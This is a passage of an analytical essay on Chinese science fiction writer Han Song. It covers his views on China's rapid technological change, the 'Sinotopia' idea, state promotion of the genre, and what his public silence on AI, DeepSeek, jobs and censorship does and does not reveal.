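The claim that science is alien to China is historically weak. Modern science was once new to Europe too, and factories disrupted English villages long before they reached Chongqing. But the English had much longer to get used to them, while Han saw a comparable change within his own lifetime. His complaint is stronger if it is about the speed of change rather than the origin of the technology, though he has not said which he means. If the problem is foreign origin, a chatbot built by a Chinese company, such as DeepSeek, is an improvement, but if the problem is speed, a successful Chinese AI company could make it worse.

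Other writers have noticed the same ambivalence in his fiction. Jia Liyuan, a literary scholar who writes science fiction as Fei Dao, calls Han's bleak fables "Gloomy China", according to ChinaFile's *The Fantastic Truth About China*. Han uses the phrase "torn generation" for writers who grew up during China's resurgence and saw how uneven it was.

Han seems to have been both impressed by China's trains and frightened of where they were going. In *再現「不可見」之物* ("Representing the 'invisible'"), Mingwei Song (2016) quotes Han's preface to *Subway*, where Han observes that the nation that built the Great Wall now has one of the world's leading rail networks for speed, length and density. In the novel, one train enters an endless tunnel and its crowded passengers mutate into something no longer human. Han told Basu that the subway stood for urban China, "moving at high speed" and never stopping.

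### The essay on China's futures

Han's essay in Twenty-First Century begins with a dinner in Beijing on 18 January 2011. In his introduction to the issue, *在香港看見科幻* ("Seeing science fiction in Hong Kong"), Mingwei Song (2022) explains that he asked Han and six other writers for essays on a set theme. The theme included "Sinotopia", a word Han had first used in a 2011 blog post.

The word "Sinotopia" comes from Mark Harrison, an Australian scholar of China who was at the dinner. Han's essay recounts their conversation. Harrison studied "China's futures" and argued that understanding them required studying Chinese science fiction, because it explored so many of them. He said that Westerners found China frightening. Han detected no hatred in this, but perhaps a little envy. When Han asked who was shaping China's future, Harrison said that the simplest answer was the Chinese Communist Party.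 He then proposed adding Sinotopia to the existing categories of utopia and dystopia.

Other foreigners have since made a similar case for reading the genre. A 2023 paper from the London School of Economics argues that we need to examine China's science fiction to understand the strategic direction of its global politics. Han partly agrees with Harrison. He writes that the stories of the following decade did reflect a wider range of futures, as the Chinese see them, and gives examples in which state-owned companies run the Moon or Mars, political commissars command fleets of starships, and people celebrate Spring Festival across infinite space and time.

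He also describes the Party as leading the genre's development with growing enthusiasm. Beijing's Party secretary and mayor both attended the 2021 China Science Fiction Convention, Gansu province sent a vice-governor to a festival in Dunhuang, and a deputy head of Chongqing's propaganda department spoke at the Xingyun Award ceremony. Cities were competing to build science fiction industrial parks. Han traces this interest to the state's plans for 2021 to 2025, which he found full of feeling for technology and the future, and to the project of national rejuvenation, which dates from 1840. The government still heavily promotes the once-taboo genre, according to India's World's *Power, Ambition and Future Thinking*, and Global Times reported that the industry's revenue reached 108.96 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in 2024.

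This promotion somewhat weakens Harrison's argument. If the Party is shaping both China's future and its science fiction, foreign readers may learn more about what the government hopes for than about what Chinese people expect. They will also miss books that were never published. Han notes that one of his examples, Liu Cixin's *China 2185*, is unpublished. In it, the country splits into a real nation and an online one that end up in conflict.

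The essay is hard to classify as praise or criticism. Han lists national achievements, including a landing on the far side of the Moon, supercomputers, aircraft carriers and the end of absolute poverty, and writes that the visions of China's science fiction writers of the 1950s seem to be coming true. A few lines later he cites a survey finding that 600 million people live on 1,000 yuan a month, about $150. He then mentions current news, including a bribery trial and power cuts. AI is not on his list of achievements, though he mentions the trade and technology wars with the United States and the restrictions on Huawei. He wrote the essay in autumn 2021, before chatbots were a likely source of national pride.

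### Who gets to imagine the future

In his Tencent talk of January 2022, Han made two claims about imagination that weren't about any particular technology. At urban and rural schools he visited, he had found "a gap in dreams" between the teenagers as well as a gap in knowledge. He also said that the ability to create new wonders depends on what dreams people have, and that this is "the power to define and speak about the future", in Pekingnology's translation.

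Han gave no figures for the dream gap, which may partly be a knowledge gap. A teenager who has never heard of gene editing is unlikely to daydream about it. Han's own childhood is consistent with this, since his interest began with the science magazines his father brought home. But the two gaps can differ, because a chatbot on a cheap phone could explain gene editing to a village teenager but would do little for one who had never thought of asking. Han did not discuss this case.

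Han made an earlier version of the claim about power that was more openly about China. In the afterword to one of his story collections, which Song quotes, he wrote that China had become the world's second-largest economy in 2011 largely on cheap labour but had no Hawking or Jobs, and he wondered whether science fiction had something to do with this. He apparently thought that a country that reads little science fiction will produce fewer original scientists and inventors.

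Han's friends tend to see the causation running the other way, from a country's development to its science fiction. According to Wang Wenjie's extracts, Wang Jinkang said at the Taishan forum in late 2025 that the centre of world science fiction almost always moves to whichever country leads in technology. Liu Cixin told the People's Daily in October 2026 that the biggest factor in the success of *The Three-Body Problem* was China's rapid economic rise, as Chen Xi reported. Han accepts this too, asking in the 2022 essay why anyone who can't get enough to eat would want to imagine the future.

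The evidence better supports the direction of influence that Wang and Liu propose. China became rich before its science fiction became famous, and DeepSeek's engineers didn't need a nation of science fiction readers to build a strong model. Imagination probably does affect what people try to build, but it gives them little power over the future without money and engineers. The same idea therefore has more effect when it comes from a government or Tencent than from a village school.

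Chen Qiufan has applied a similar idea directly to AI, arguing in a 2025 paper that building AI science fiction with Chinese characteristics is a strategic need because it helps China compete for cultural influence and shape the direction of technology. Han's phrase about the power to "define and speak about" the future sounds close to this, and may translate the same official-sounding term, *huayuquan* ("discourse power"). In the talk, however, Han spoke about humanity's future and the next generation's curiosity, and did not mention beating another country.

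### What he has said since 2022

The New York Times profile of May 2025 is the obvious place to look for Han's views on AI and China, since its title refers to "China's rise". Apart from his use of DeepSeek, though, Wikipedia's summary contains nothing from him on the questions that most people would ask a Chinese writer about AI:

- **Competition with the United States.** He has no known comment on the AI race. The 2022 essay mentions the technology war only in general terms, and his novels about America and China came much earlier.
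- **DeepSeek as a Chinese success.** He is known to have used it, but not to have taken pride in it. His choice of a Chinese chatbot isn't evidence of patriotism, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China.
- **Jobs.** Nothing is known beyond his remarks about his own writing.
- **Journalism.** He has spent more than thirty years at a news agency, and no comment from him on AI in newsrooms has turned up.
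- **Censorship.** He has no known comment on how Chinese chatbots handle forbidden subjects. In the 2022 essay he asks whether Sinotopia resembles the world of Zhang Ran's story "Ether", where simple technology replaces every sensitive word and people feel that all is well. But he was asking about another writer's story, a year before ChatGPT.

Han's fiction does not fill these gaps. His story "My Fatherland Does Not Dream", which Song dates to 2002, is about economic growth and political control. In Song's account of it, the government hides microwaves in the evening television news to make the whole population sleepwalk to work at night, and the economy booms. The story does not show whether Han thinks chatbots will make people work more or less.

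### Patriot or critic

Han can be read as a patriot who wants China to master technology, given the "we" in the China Daily profile, his regret that China had no Hawking or Jobs, his crediting the Party for the science fiction boom, and his wish to cultivate young people's imagination. He can also be read as a critic who fears what rapid mastery does to people. The evidence for this is the monsters, the endless subway, and the Tencent talk, in which he advised caution about loudly proclaimed dreams and said that people's demand for basic necessities was growing faster than their appetite for cutting-edge technology.

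Both readings are right about Han from 2011 to 2022, and they conflict less than they seem to, because a man can want his country to be strong and still hate what it does to his neighbours along the way. The reading of Han as a critic is somewhat better supported, since criticism is riskier than praise for a state journalist. His famous "alien entities" remark is weaker evidence of independence than one might expect, because it blames a Western model of development, which is fairly safe in a Chinese state newspaper. The passage on incomes in the Hong Kong essay is better evidence.

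Someone who reads Han as a patriot would presumably expect him to welcome DeepSeek, while someone who reads him as a critic would expect him to worry about how fast everyone had adopted it. His only known reaction was to DeepSeek's effect on his own writing, and that reaction fits either reading.

### What his silence is worth

PEN America attributes Han's reticence to his job at Xinhua, which would explain some of his silences on AI better than others. Neither AI replacing humanity nor AI taking jobs is a forbidden subject. State media printed Liu's remark that the future may not belong to humans. In *现实的引力与想象的边界* ("The gravity of reality and the boundaries of imagination"), Mi, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) published a conversation from a forum that a state research institute organised that March. Asked whether AI might make people obsolete, Liu replied that it could eventually take over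 most human work, starting with the repetitive parts.

Han could probably say as much without trouble, so if he were very worried about jobs, we might expect to have heard about it. That we haven't is only weak evidence that he isn't, because he may have discussed the subject in the full New York Times interview, or in Chinese posts and talks that are missing from the record. His illness may also have led him to speak in public less often, although he was well enough to join the Taishan panel.

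We can infer almost nothing from Han's silence on AI censorship. He would have good reason not to discuss it if he thought it was dangerous, and little reason to bring it up if he thought it was harmless. The same is true of AI in journalism, since almost any frank comment from a senior Xinhua editor would be a comment on his employer. It is also true, to a lesser extent, of rivalry with the United States, where he could safely express views on only one side.

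Liu is also an imperfect guide to what Han can say, because Liu is far more famous and, unlike Han, is not a Xinhua editor. Han may face limits that have little to do with the subject. In the summer of 2018 he was due to speak at a conference in Hong Kong, but restrictions on his travel documents kept him in Beijing, according to Song, who doesn't say whether Han's job was the cause. Han appeared by video on a giant screen instead. He and the audience photographed each other with their phones, but nobody recorded what he said.
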